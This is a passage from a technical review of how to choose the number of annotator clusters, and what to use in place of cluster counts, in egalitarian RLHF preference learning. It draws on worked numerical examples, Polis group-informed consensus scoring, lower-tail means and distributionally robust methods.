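These are good results, but the elbow rule is a weak baseline, and Zuccato and colleagues did not compare their method with BIC or held-out likelihood. The smallest cluster contained a quarter of the people, so the simulations did not test the method on small minorities.

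They also set the concentration parameter by hand, at 0.025, which strongly favours few clusters. Suppose the type-c annotator in the running example shares a cluster with the three of type b. In the algorithm, the odds of her leaving it for a new one are

$$\frac{\alpha}{3}\times\frac{\text{probability of her choices, averaged over all possible types}}{\text{probability of her choices in the current cluster}}.$$

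With $\alpha=1$, the second fraction has to exceed 3 before leaving is more likely than staying. With $\alpha=0.025$, it has to exceed 120, or 4,000 if she shares the cluster with 100 people. So $\alpha$ and the size of a person's current cluster together determine how unusual she must be to count as a separate group.

Zuccato and colleagues then clustered 206 users of the website MovieLens by their film ratings. The elbow plot was compatible with two, six or eight clusters. The Dirichlet process gave two clusters a posterior probability of about 98%. Its concentration parameter was 0.007, which implies a prior probability of about 96% that everyone belongs to one cluster. The data were strong enough to outweigh this prior and support a second cluster, but the prior would have counted similarly against a third. Their default way of summarising the samples did not produce a meaningful division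 into two groups, so they used two other methods, which gave different assignments for eight users.

They also removed one comparison per user and tried to predict it. The Dirichlet process and a finite mixture with two clusters both gave the correct order an average probability of 0.68. This test does not show whether two was the best number of clusters, because they did not report results for six or eight.

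Unlike a single best number, a posterior distribution over $K$ lets the developer account for the chance that the most probable $K$ is wrong. In the running example, suppose she assigns 70% probability to two clusters and 30% to three. She picks policy B if she uses only the more probable number. If she instead averages each policy's lowest cluster mean over both possibilities, policy B scores $0.7\times0.575+0.3\times0.2\approx0.46$ and policy C scores 0.5, so she picks C. Policy C wins whenever the probability of three clusters is above 20%, because B has only a small advantage if there are two clusters and a large disadvantage if there are three.

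## Choosing the cluster count by downstream performance

A developer cares about statistical fit only as a means to a policy that serves people well. She can test policies directly by training one for each value of $K$ and keeping the $K$ whose policy does best. She can't compare them by their lowest cluster mean, even though maxmin training maximises it, because the clusters change with $K$.

In the running example, the best achievable lowest cluster mean is 0.67 with one cluster, 0.575 with two and 0.5 with three. A developer who picks the highest score therefore chooses $K=1$ and policy A, which gives the type-c annotator 0.1. The refinement result shows that splitting clusters can never raise this score, so one cluster always scores at least as high as any larger number. The largest regret rises from 0 to 0.25 to 0.3 as the number of clusters goes from one to three, so minimizing it also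 selects one cluster.

If the clusters are not nested, a larger $K$ can score higher, but possibly for reasons unrelated to how well the policy serves anyone. Estimated scores are even harder to compare, because smaller clusters make the minimum noisier and reduce the pooling error in each reward model.

### A fixed yardstick

A fair comparison scores every policy on the same people, in the same groups, by the same measure:

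1. Before clustering, set some annotators aside and decide how to score a policy on them.
2. For each $K$, cluster the remaining annotators and train a policy.
3. Ask the held-out annotators to compare each policy's responses with those of one reference policy.
4. Score every policy as decided in step 1, and keep the $K$ with the best score.

The developer can measure downstream performance by the average score over everyone, the lowest individual score, or the lowest mean score among fixed audit groups, which are defined by something other than the clustering, such as language or country. Suppose the ten annotators in the running example speak two languages. Five people of type a speak the first, and the other five (one of type a, three of type b and one of type c) speak the second. The table shows the scores of the policy that maxmin training selects for each $K$. For simplicity, these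 scores use the ten annotators' true rewards instead of held-out judgements.

| Yardstick | $K=1$ (policy A) | $K=2$ (policy B) | $K=3$ (policy C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | **0.67** | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Lower mean of the two language groups | 0.44 | **0.58** | 0.50 |
| Lowest individual reward | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.50** |

Each performance measure favours a different $K$, and the developer can't tell from the annotators' choices which measure is right. The ethical question is now which measure to use, instead of how many clusters.

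That is still an improvement, because other people can understand and dispute a standard like "the lowest mean among speakers of any of our twelve supported languages", and its meaning stays the same when the developer hires more annotators or changes the clustering algorithm. Audit groups bring back the question of how finely to divide people, but she can answer it by asking who needs protection, before she knows which $K$ her answer will favour.

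Downstream performance needs to be measured on the same scale for everyone. One option is each person's win rate, the share of comparisons in which they prefer the policy's response to the reference policy's. It lies between 0 and 1 but ignores how strong their preferences are. Each person should also give new judgements of the finished policies, because scores from the fitted reward models would be inflated for policies that exploit errors in the models that trained them.

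Measured win rates are still noisy. If ten held-out annotators each judge 20 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. For a policy that serves all ten equally well, the lowest measured win rate is then about 17 points too low on average. This error doesn't penalise large values of $K$ in themselves, because the number of people no longer grows with $K$, but it still penalises the most equal policies. Larger audit groups or more judgements per person reduce it.

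One reason to use a good performance measure for choosing $K$, rather than for training the policy directly, is that held-out judgements are scarce and training on them would invite the optimizer's curse. Choosing among three equally good policies inflates the winner's score by only 0.85 standard errors on average, if the errors are independent. But choosing $K$ limits the developer to the policies that some value of $K$ produces, and these may not include the best policy by her measure.

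### Tuning on simulated groups

Chidambaram and colleagues tuned $K$ on simulated data, so they knew the true groups. Their first dataset uses opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of 1,500 simulated training users belongs to one country and answers 32 questions, with each answer drawn from that country's poll results. For example, a simulated Mexican user supports using the army against drug traffickers with 84% probability. The rejected response is another option picked at random. The second dataset is the one with three simulated personalities, described earlier.

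For each $K$, they trained one policy per cluster, then found the policy that best suited the validation data from each country or personality. They judged this by accuracy, the share of choices that the policy predicts correctly, and by reward margin, the average gap between its implicit rewards for the chosen and rejected responses. In both datasets, reward margins peaked at four clusters or rose only slightly beyond that. Accuracy showed no trend. They chose $K=4$ for both datasets, although they had generated one from three personalities.

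This measure uses the same validation groups for every $K$. But it scores each group on the best of $K$ policies, and adding a policy to a set never makes the best one worse. It therefore tends to favour large values of $K$, much as the lowest cluster mean tends to favour small ones. Choosing the $K$ where the score levels off is a sensible response, but only if the score measures something that matters.

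The table gives the test results for the poll data, with accuracy in per cent. The two-cluster row comes from a simpler method that groups users by the text of the answers they preferred. The last row comes from policies trained on large datasets with the true country labels.

| Training | Policies | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Average accuracy | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
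| One model for everyone | 1 | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 73.0 | 1.03 |
| Simple clusters | 2 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 | 73.3 | 1.11 |
| EM clusters | 4 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 1.38 |
| True countries | 4 | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 1.11 |

The four EM policies have a 24% larger margin than the policies trained on the true countries but are slightly less accurate. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the clustering found structure within the countries. Overconfidence would produce the same pattern, because doubling all of a policy's implicit rewards doubles its margin without changing its predictions.

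Average accuracy is only half a point higher with four clusters than with one. Accuracy for the worst-served country, Britain, rises 2.9 points, from 68.1% to 71.0%, while Indonesia's falls 1.7 points. If each figure is based on 256 examples, the evaluation size in the listed settings, its standard error is nearly three points. These results therefore provide little evidence of a difference between one cluster and four on any accuracy-based measure.

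The tuning also evaluated sets of policies, with each group served by the policy that suited it best, but the method ultimately produces a single policy that minimises the largest regret. A good $K$ for the set may be a poor one for the single policy. The next table shows the regrets that Chidambaram and colleagues report for that final policy and two alternatives, with each policy's largest regret on each dataset in bold.

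| Cluster | Policy trained to minimise the largest regret | One model for everyone | Random choice among the four cluster policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls, first | 0 | 0.78 | 2.84 |
| Polls, second | 0 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Polls, third | **1.73** | **3.18** | **3.54** |
| Polls, fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personalities, first | 0 | 0 | 5.98 |
| Personalities, second | **3.44** | **4.14** | **6.26** |
| Personalities, third | 0 | 0 | 4.44 |
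| Personalities, fourth | 1.74 | 1.46 | 4.80 |

Compared with one model for everyone, regret training cuts the largest regret by 46% on the polls and by 17% on the personalities. Both comparisons are fair because $K$ is the same throughout, but they can't show whether four clusters was a good choice. The rows are the clusters the algorithm found, which is why three personalities appear as four groups. A run with three clusters would have had different groups and different benchmarks. The researchers knew every simulated user's personality, so they could have measured regret for the three true personalities, which would have been comparable across values of $K$.

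Testing many values of $K$ also takes a lot of computation. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of clusters, and computing time grows at least as fast, because more clusters may need more rounds of EM. With a seven-billion-parameter model on eight high-end graphics processors, one training run took about 15 minutes. If each of the five EM rounds retrains every policy, four clusters need 20 runs, or five hours, and trying every $K$ from one to six needs 105 runs, or about 26 hours. Training the final policy takes roughly six hours more, and a developer who wants to judge each $K$ by its final policy has to repeat that training for every value.

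### When each cluster gets its own policy

Some developers have a practical reason to limit $K$. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers robots such as powered exoskeletons, which help people walk. In the United States, medical exoskeletons need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, so a company could hardly release a separately trained policy for every user. The paper's method, PREC, sorts users into $K$ clusters and trains one policy for each. The company sets $K$ according to how many policies it can validate.

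This reason for a small $K$ does not apply to maxmin training, which produces one policy to validate regardless of the number of clusters. The experiments are still useful because they score every $K$ by the same measures. Kim and colleagues simulated 30 users for each of four simulated walking robots. Each user gives her own weights to three qualities, such as a steady posture or low energy use, and labels a short clip of movement "good" if its weighted score is above 0.5. Users labelled 50 or 100 clips each, depending on the robot. A user's welfare is her weighted score for the way her cluster's policy moves. The researchers report three summaries of welfare over the same 30 users: the average, the average among the worst-off 30% (nine users), and the geometric mean.

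The researchers compared two, three and five clusters with several other methods, including one policy for everyone and one policy per user. With accurate labels, three and five clusters beat all the other methods on every robot and by all three measures. Two clusters usually did too. The pattern mostly held when they corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

It may seem surprising that utilitarian and egalitarian yardsticks agree here, when they disagreed so sharply in the running example. The difference is that each cluster gets its own policy, so clusters don't compete. Applied to the running example, with each cluster given the policy that is best for its average member, this approach gives:

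| $K$ | Type a | Type b | Type c | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.5 |

With personalised policies and known rewards, splitting a cluster can never lower the mean reward, because both parts can keep the old cluster's policy. The only reasons to avoid more clusters are estimation error, extra compute and extra validation work. With maxmin training, however, moving from one cluster to three lowered the reward of each of the six type-a annotators by 0.4. A result that favours many clusters for personalised policies is therefore weak evidence for using many clusters in a maxmin objective.

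The best $K$ also depends on how many labels each person supplies. For one robot, Kim and colleagues varied this number from 10 to 500. With 50 labels or fewer, clustering generally did much better than one policy per user. With 500, one policy per user had the highest average and the highest geometric mean. For the worst-off 30%, however, the single shared policy ($K=1$) was the best or nearly the best when labels were few, and its advantage disappeared as labels increased. An egalitarian criterion can therefore favour $K=1$ when data are scarce, presumably because a person whom the algorithm puts in the wrong cluster can be worse off than under the shared policy.

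Sorting users into clusters becomes harder as $K$ grows. Measured on the users' true weights, PREC's clusters had a silhouette score of 0.64 with two clusters, 0.61 with three and 0.54 with five. The score fell from 0.62 to 0.27 for the best of the competing methods, which estimated each user's preferences separately before clustering the estimates.

PREC limits the damage from small clusters with a "leak". When it fits a cluster's reward model, it gives each member full weight and everyone else 5%. Outsiders' share of the total weight therefore grows as clusters get smaller. If 30 users supply equally many labels and form two equal clusters, outsiders supply about 5% of the weight in each. With five equal clusters, they supply 17%. For a cluster of one person, the other 29 users have a combined weight of 1.45 against that person's 1, so they supply 59%. The leak works like the shrinkage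 described earlier, so setting $K$ to 30 would not represent 30 separate people.

### What other methods count

Many papers report a value of $K$ that suits their data, but these values are not always comparable. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used clusters of people. They learned a 16-number vector for each of 21 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, then split the annotators into two groups. A single reward model predicted 52.1% of choices in the test data, while the two groups' own models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%.

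If the two groups together make up the same test data, clustering raised overall accuracy by between 0.6 and 1.1 points. The study does not report the single model's accuracy for each group, so we can't tell whether both groups gained. If the groups were equal in size, for example, the single model could have been right 53.5% of the time for the first group and 50.8% for the second, and clustering would then have lowered accuracy for the first group. The groups may also be due to chance. The most similar pair that Shashidhar and colleagues list for these vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.45, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Among 21 random vectors with the same number of entries, about seven of the 210 pairs would be at least as similar.

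In other methods, such as *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), $K$ is the number of prototypes, and each person is described as a weighted mixture of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. *PAL* chooses $K$ by cross-validation and reports that more diverse preferences need more prototypes. It uses $K=2$ for a version of the Reddit data in which a majority prefers long summaries and a minority prefers short ones, so the correct $K$ was known in advance.

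Prototypes have an attractive property for an egalitarian. In one version of PAL, a person's reward is the same weighted mixture of the prototypes' rewards. Let $q_k(\pi)$ be the average reward of prototype $k$ under policy $\pi$, and $a_{ik}$ the weight of prototype $k$ in person $i$. Then

$$u_i(\pi)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{ik}\,q_k(\pi)\;\ge\;\min_k q_k(\pi).$$

If the model is correct, each person's reward is a weighted average of the prototype rewards, so the lowest prototype reward is a lower bound on everyone's reward, even with a small $K$. Maximising it raises that bound. Maximising the lowest cluster mean gives no such guarantee, because some people in a cluster can fall far below its mean. However, a prototype may represent nobody. Suppose two prototypes have rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and no one's weight on the second exceeds 40%. The worst-off person then gets at least $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2=0.56$,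 but the objective scores the policy at 0.2. The comparison between prototypes also still depends on the zero point and scale of each one's reward.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Meta Reward Modeling, in which each user also has her own weights for combining $K$ basic reward functions. Going from one function to two improved predictions slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference, so the researchers used two. This doesn't show how many groups of people there are, since different weights on two functions can represent a continuum of tastes.

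They also report accuracy for the worst-predicted 10%, 20% and 50% of users, a measure defined the same way for every $K$. In the PRISM dataset, the method predicted 64.8% of choices by users it had trained on, but only 37.9% for the worst tenth. Much of that gap could be chance. If every user had ten test comparisons and a true accuracy of 65%, the worst tenth would average about 37%. Such a figure can help compare methods tested on the same comparisons, but it doesn't show how badly a method serves any user.

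*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture model that assigns types to single comparisons instead of to annotators. Its $K$ counts kinds of judgement, such as valuing clarity or humour, and one person can make several kinds. A second model, the router, weights the $K$ reward models based on the prompt and any stated context. On a dataset with nine labelled qualities, one or five reward models were too few, but performance stayed stable as $K$ grew further. Shen and colleagues conclude that too large a $K$ does little harm because redundant reward models tend to get low weights, though the router then needs more labelled examples. They suggest merging reward models whose predictions are highly correlated.

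Part of this stability comes from the measure, which again takes the best of $K$ reward models for each quality. One of the nine qualities has only 53 test comparisons. If ten reward models all had a true accuracy of 80% on it and their errors were independent, the best would score about 88%.

More importantly, the conclusion doesn't transfer to maxmin. A router can give no weight to an unnecessary or badly fitted reward model, but a maxmin objective gives full weight to whichever model has the lowest score. One of MiCRo's ten reward models agreed with the labels only 4% of the time on factual accuracy and 9% on clarity. This does no harm if the router uses that model only for creative prompts, but in a maxmin objective the model could stop the policy from becoming clearer or more accurate.

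### Opinion groups in Polis

Polis is an online platform for large public discussions, and its results depend on a number of groups that its software chooses automatically. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. Polis places people with similar votes close together, tries dividing them into two to five groups, and keeps the number of groups with the highest silhouette score. This score is undefined for a single group, so Polis creates at least two groups even when participants agree about nearly everything.

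Polis then scores each statement by group-informed consensus. If $N_g$ members of group $g$ voted on a statement and $A_g$ of them agreed, the score is

$$\prod_{g=1}^{K}\frac{A_g+1}{N_g+2}.$$

Each factor is roughly the share of the group that agrees, and the added constants keep it from being extreme when the group has few votes. The score is a product that weights every group equally regardless of size, so a statement that one group rejects scores low however popular it is elsewhere.

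In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked roughly 1,000 Americans which rules an AI system should follow, and Polis found two opinion groups. Statements with high group-informed consensus became the basis of a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic used to train a language model. The number of groups therefore affected which principles the model learned.

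An invented case shows how much it could matter. Suppose 600 participants are of type a, 300 of type b and 100 of type c, everyone votes on every statement, and a statement needs a score of at least 0.4 to pass. The table ignores the small added constants.

| Statement | Agreement among a / b / c | Two groups: a, b + c | Three groups: a, b, c | Three groups: half of a, half of a, b + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
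| 1 | 90% / 50% / 50% | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 70% / 70% / 70% | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 80% / 80% / 20% | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.42 |

With two groups, all three statements pass and statement 3 ranks first, but giving type c its own group makes all three fail and moves statement 3 to last place. The scores drop partly because each added group multiplies them by another number below one. A statement that 80% of every group supports scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. Taking the $K$-th root of the score would remove this effect, but the order of the statements would still depend on the groups.

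In the last column, the third group comes from splitting type a in two. The halves vote identically on these three statements, though they might disagree about others. Type a's opinion now enters the product twice. Statements 1 and 3 pass, and statement 2 fails, although it is the only one with majority support in every type.

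## Egalitarian objectives that do not depend on a cluster count

When a developer uses $K$ to decide how far to protect the worst-off, the share of people she protects depends on the resulting clusters. She can instead set that share directly.

### The lower-tail mean

Let $u_{(1)}\le\dots\le u_{(n)}$ be the annotators' rewards under policy $\pi$ in increasing order. If $fn$ is a whole number, the lower-tail mean for the worst-off fraction $f$ is

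$$T_f(\pi)=\frac{1}{fn}\sum_{i=1}^{fn}u_{(i)}(\pi).$$

Otherwise the last person counts in part. At $f=1$ this is the overall mean, and for any $f$ up to $1/n$ it is the lowest individual reward, so $f$ covers the same range as $K$. In the running example:

| Fraction $f$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.67** | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | **0.52** | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.50** |

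The developer picks policy C for fractions below 0.4, B between 0.4 and about 0.63, and A above that. She has to defend her choice of fraction instead of her choice of $K$. Unlike $K$, the fraction has a fixed meaning, since 0.1 always refers to the worst-off tenth.

In finance, the same quantity is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits Williamson and Menon with proposing it in 2019 as a measure of fairness. But in work on RLHF, CVaR usually concerns responses, not people. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that maximises the average reward of a policy's worst responses. A policy that occasionally gives everyone a terrible response scores poorly on that measure, even if it treats all annotators alike.

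A developer can also compare policies at every fraction $f$, as Ding and colleagues did when they plotted the gains from their labelling method. If one policy has the highest lower-tail mean at every fraction, she doesn't need to choose $f$. The curves for A, B and C cross, so she needs to choose $f$ in this case.

### How the fraction relates to cluster shares

Suppose every cluster holds at least a share $\alpha$ of annotators. Then, for every policy,

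$$T_\alpha(\pi)\;\le\;\min_k \bar u_k(\pi).$$

To see why, take a cluster with share $w\ge\alpha$. No group of that size has a lower mean than the worst-off fraction $w$ of annotators, so the cluster's mean is at least $T_w$. Also, $T_w\ge T_\alpha$, because expanding the group from the worst-off $\alpha$ to the worst-off $w$ only adds annotators at least as well off as those already in it.

The bound holds for every clustering with clusters that large. A developer who maximises $T_\alpha$ therefore raises the lower bound for all of these clusters without knowing how many there are or which annotators belong to each.

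The floor set by the lower-tail mean can be well below the lowest cluster mean. In the two-cluster solution of the running example, the smaller cluster contains 0.4 of the annotators. Under policy A, its members are the four worst-off people, so the lower-tail mean at 0.4 and the lowest cluster mean are both 0.325. Under policy B, the four worst-off people are the type-c annotator and three of type a. Their mean is 0.5, while the lowest cluster mean is 0.575. Maxmin over two clusters ranks B above C, but the lower-tail mean at 0.4 is the same for both. The lower-tail mean groups people by how they fare, as Rawls did, instead of by what they prefer.

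However, for any fraction below 1, the developer has to estimate each person's reward and put the rewards on a common scale, as she does when $K=n$. If 1,000 annotators are equally well off and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest estimate is on average $3.2\sigma$ too low. The mean of the lowest tenth is on average $1.8\sigma$ too low, and adding annotators does not change this error.

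### Training with a minimum group share

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of protecting groups that nobody has identified. It studies systems that companies retrain on their users' data, such as speech recognisers. People whom the system serves badly tend to leave, so their share of the data falls and the next version serves them even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that users come from several groups, but that the developer doesn't know how many groups there are or who belongs to each. The developer supplies only $\alpha_{\min}$, a lower bound on the smallest group's share.

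Their method is a form of distributionally robust optimization. It minimises the average loss under the worst reweighting of the data, among all reweightings whose chi-square divergence from the original data is at most

$$r=\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\Big)^2.$$

These reweightings include putting all the weight on any one group, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as every group's loss. For small groups, $r$ is larger than necessary. If $\alpha_{\min}=0.1$, then $r=81$, although putting all the weight on a tenth of the population requires a divergence of only 9.

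*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the lower-tail mean gives a tighter bound than the chi-square objective. With $\alpha_{\min}=0.5$ in the running example, the chi-square objective is the mean reward minus one standard deviation, which is 0.38 for policy A, 0.45 for B and 0.50 for C. The developer therefore picks C, but would pick B using the lower-tail mean at 0.5.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on autocomplete for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained small language models on different mixtures of the two dialects and had 1,000 crowdworkers retype tweets with the models' help. They then used the workers' answers to simulate how satisfaction and user numbers would change over time. Robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of minority users who would stay from 70%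 to 85%, while the majority did slightly worse. But the researchers assigned workers to a dialect whether or not they spoke it, so this is weak evidence about real minority users.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, found that applying CVaR to a language model's training text failed when it was applied to single sentences. After ordinary training on a mixture of 10% restaurant reviews and 90% news, the model's perplexity on reviews, which is lower when it predicts text better, was 43. Using CVaR to minimize loss on the worst fifth of sentences gave a perplexity above 80, because that fifth could consist entirely of garbled text.

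Oren and colleagues then sorted the sentences into ten topics and applied CVaR to the topics. They measured each topic's loss relative to a simple model fitted to that topic alone, much as regret compares a cluster with its own best policy, because training otherwise concentrated on topics that are inherently hard to predict. This lowered perplexity by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training.

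Using ten topics reintroduces a cluster count, which Oren and colleagues chose because it gave stable groups of similar sentences. The count matters less here than in plain maxmin because the fraction $f$ limits each cluster's weight. With $f=0.2$, a cluster that holds 2% of annotators can have at most a tenth of the total weight. However finely the developer splits the clusters, the objective cannot fall below the lower-tail mean over individuals.

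Several later methods for preference data protect against other risks. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) minimises the largest loss among known groups, such as people from different countries. *TPO* (2026) also takes the groups as given, but allows for changes in group weights, prompts and labels. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) considers every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) starts with a separate reward function for each user but reduces the problem to uncertainty about the mean reward. It therefore guards against errors in the reward model and gives the worst-off user no special protection.

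### Careless annotators in the tail

People with low estimated rewards may be badly served, or they may have clicked at random. Hashimoto and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that a high-loss group created by an adversary can look just like a minority. At $f=0.1$, each person in the tail gets ten times the weight they would have under equal weighting, so mistakes in their labels count ten times as much. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same amplification when the tail consists of an AI system's worst runs. More data may not help, according to *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), partly because the same person can judge differently at different times.

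Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. Robust training was unstable and less accurate than ordinary training, but it became stable after they removed the 1,000 training cases (out of 5,049) that an ordinary model fitted worst. When they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, robust training deteriorated sharply again, while ordinary training barely changed.

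Their remedy, DORO, leaves out a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the hardest cases at each training step and applies the robust objective to the rest. The table shows the percentage accuracy for the worst-served group.

| Training | COMPAS (reoffending) | CelebA (hair colour in photos) | CivilComments (toxic comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
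| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |

DORO does best on all three datasets, though on CivilComments its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of plain CVaR. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that DORO's filtering is a heuristic that can fail even at estimating a simple mean.

Filtering can also remove the people the developer wants to protect. Suppose she ignores the lowest-scoring annotator under each policy and compares the next lowest. In the first case, one type-a annotator clicks at random and has the same fitted rewards as before (0 under A, 0.3 under B and 0.1 under C). The lowest remaining rewards are 0.1 under A, 0.3 under B and 0.5 under C, so the developer correctly picks C. In the second case, everyone answers carefully, and the rule ignores the type-c annotator under A and B. The lowest remaining rewards are then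 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, so she picks B.

In this example, a larger fraction works better than filtering. At $f=0.2$, the developer averages the two lowest rewards and picks C whether or not the careless annotator is present. She could also repeat some comparisons and check whether the annotators in the tail contradict themselves.

The fraction that works best in training may be very different from the share of people a developer wants to protect. On CelebA, DORO served the worst-off group best with a fraction of 0.25, although the smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data. Zhai and colleagues could find this value because they had group labels for the validation data, and they describe choosing a model without such labels as very hard. A developer can train with whatever fraction works, then judge the finished policies at the fraction she has justified. *Evaluating Model Performance Under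 Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) uses the worst-case group only to evaluate models before deployment.

A developer may also be unable to describe the people in the tail. She can say how many she protects, but, as *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) points out, they may be scattered across the usual demographic categories.

### Named groups with their own benchmarks

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) introduces Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which uses groups specified before training. The groups may overlap, and the system requires each user's group memberships. It can then treat users differently, so it does not need one compromise for everyone.

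For a prompt with $m$ candidate responses, the policy gives each user a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over the responses. Brodkey and colleagues judge the result for group $k$ by its distortion,

$$\mathrm{Dist}_k(\pi)=\frac{\max_q W_k(q)}{W_k(\pi)},$$

where $W_k$ is the average utility of the group's members, and $q$ ranges over fixed lotteries that treat all members alike. Both the policy and these lotteries must stay within a set distance $\tau$ of a reference lottery. A distortion of 1 means that the policy serves the group as well as its best fixed lottery does, and 1.25 means that it delivers 80% as much utility. The measure of Gölz and colleagues, described earlier, is the worst case of this ratio for the whole population.

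Multiplying a group's utilities by a constant leaves its distortion unchanged, but adding a constant does not. For example, if all the type-c annotator's rewards rise by 0.4, her distortion under policy A falls from 5 to 1.8. Adding a constant to the utilities leaves regret unchanged, but multiplying them by a constant multiplies regret by the same factor.

If the groups didn't overlap, the developer could train a separate lottery for each one. But ten overlapping groups allow up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, which would leave very little data for each combination. GLHF instead keeps one lottery and one weight per group. Each annotator's lottery is a weighted mixture of her groups' lotteries, and the algorithm uses her single comparison to update every group she belongs to. The final policy is the average of the policies from all the rounds.

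Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no fixed lottery beats the policy within any group by more than a small margin. The margin is the probability of winning a comparison minus the probability of losing it. If $T$ annotators take part, a share $p_k$ of the population belongs to group $k$, and the algorithm chooses which responses to compare, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_k=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)\,\big(1+\tau+\log(K/\delta)+\log\log(eT)\big)}{T\,p_k}}\right).$$

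Here $K$ is the number of named groups, and the error depends on it only through its logarithm, because each person's choice informs every group she belongs to. Adding a group takes no data away from the others, whereas adding a cluster does. Small groups are still a problem because the error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p_k}$, so a group a quarter of the size has twice the error.

If choices also follow a Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness $\beta$ for everyone, the result limits distortion too. With unlimited data, no group's distortion exceeds

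$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1},$$

which is 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and 2.07 at $\beta=4$. The bound approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response, provided that the policy may drift far enough to serve it.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on a survey in which 3,369 people had rated four coffees. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison, and held-out people's ratings served as utilities. In a second study, a language model simulated people of different ages and backgrounds rating six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table gives the distortion of the worst-served group in each run, averaged over runs.

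| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with named groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Most of the gain comes from giving different groups different lotteries, which the other three methods could not do. None of those methods aimed to help the worst-off group either. Handing out the coffees at random did almost as well as GLHF. The results are much better than the theory guarantees for a sample of this size. At 95% confidence, the full formula gives a margin of about 0.85 for the whole population and 2.6 for people aged 45 or over, although no margin can exceed 1.

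Instead of choosing a cluster count, the developer, or someone she consults, has to list the groups. For the coffee study, Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgement, after exploring the data and then looking at a reserved sample. One group was everyone, and the other five included women, people aged 45 or over and people with little coffee expertise.

Groups that are not on the list get no specific protection. If the developer in the running example names only the two language groups, the best fixed policy for the second group is B, which gives the type-c annotator 0.2. Overlap between groups can also hide people whom a policy serves badly. If there are three equally common types, and one group contains the first two while another contains the last two, a policy that serves only the middle type delivers half of each group's best utility but only a third of the population's best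 utility, because the middle type counts in both groups. Listing everyone as an additional group adds a guarantee for the population as a whole.

### Reproducing the split of opinion

Pairwise calibration needs neither groups nor annotators' identities. The method, which *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* introduces, fits a small set of $k$ reward functions with weights that add up to one. For each pair of responses, let $p^*$ be the fraction of annotators who prefer the first, and $\hat p$ the total weight of the reward functions that do. The set is $\varepsilon$-calibrated if

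$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

averaged over prompts and pairs of responses. The number of functions this takes is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. The size $k$ thus controls how closely the set reproduces the splits of opinion.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so in practice the method adds one function at a time and fits each to the remaining gap between $\hat p$ and $p^*$. The experiments used an eight-billion-parameter language model and four datasets with several judgements per comparison. Two to four functions often matched the splits in these judgements better than any single function could, and the gains tapered off around six.

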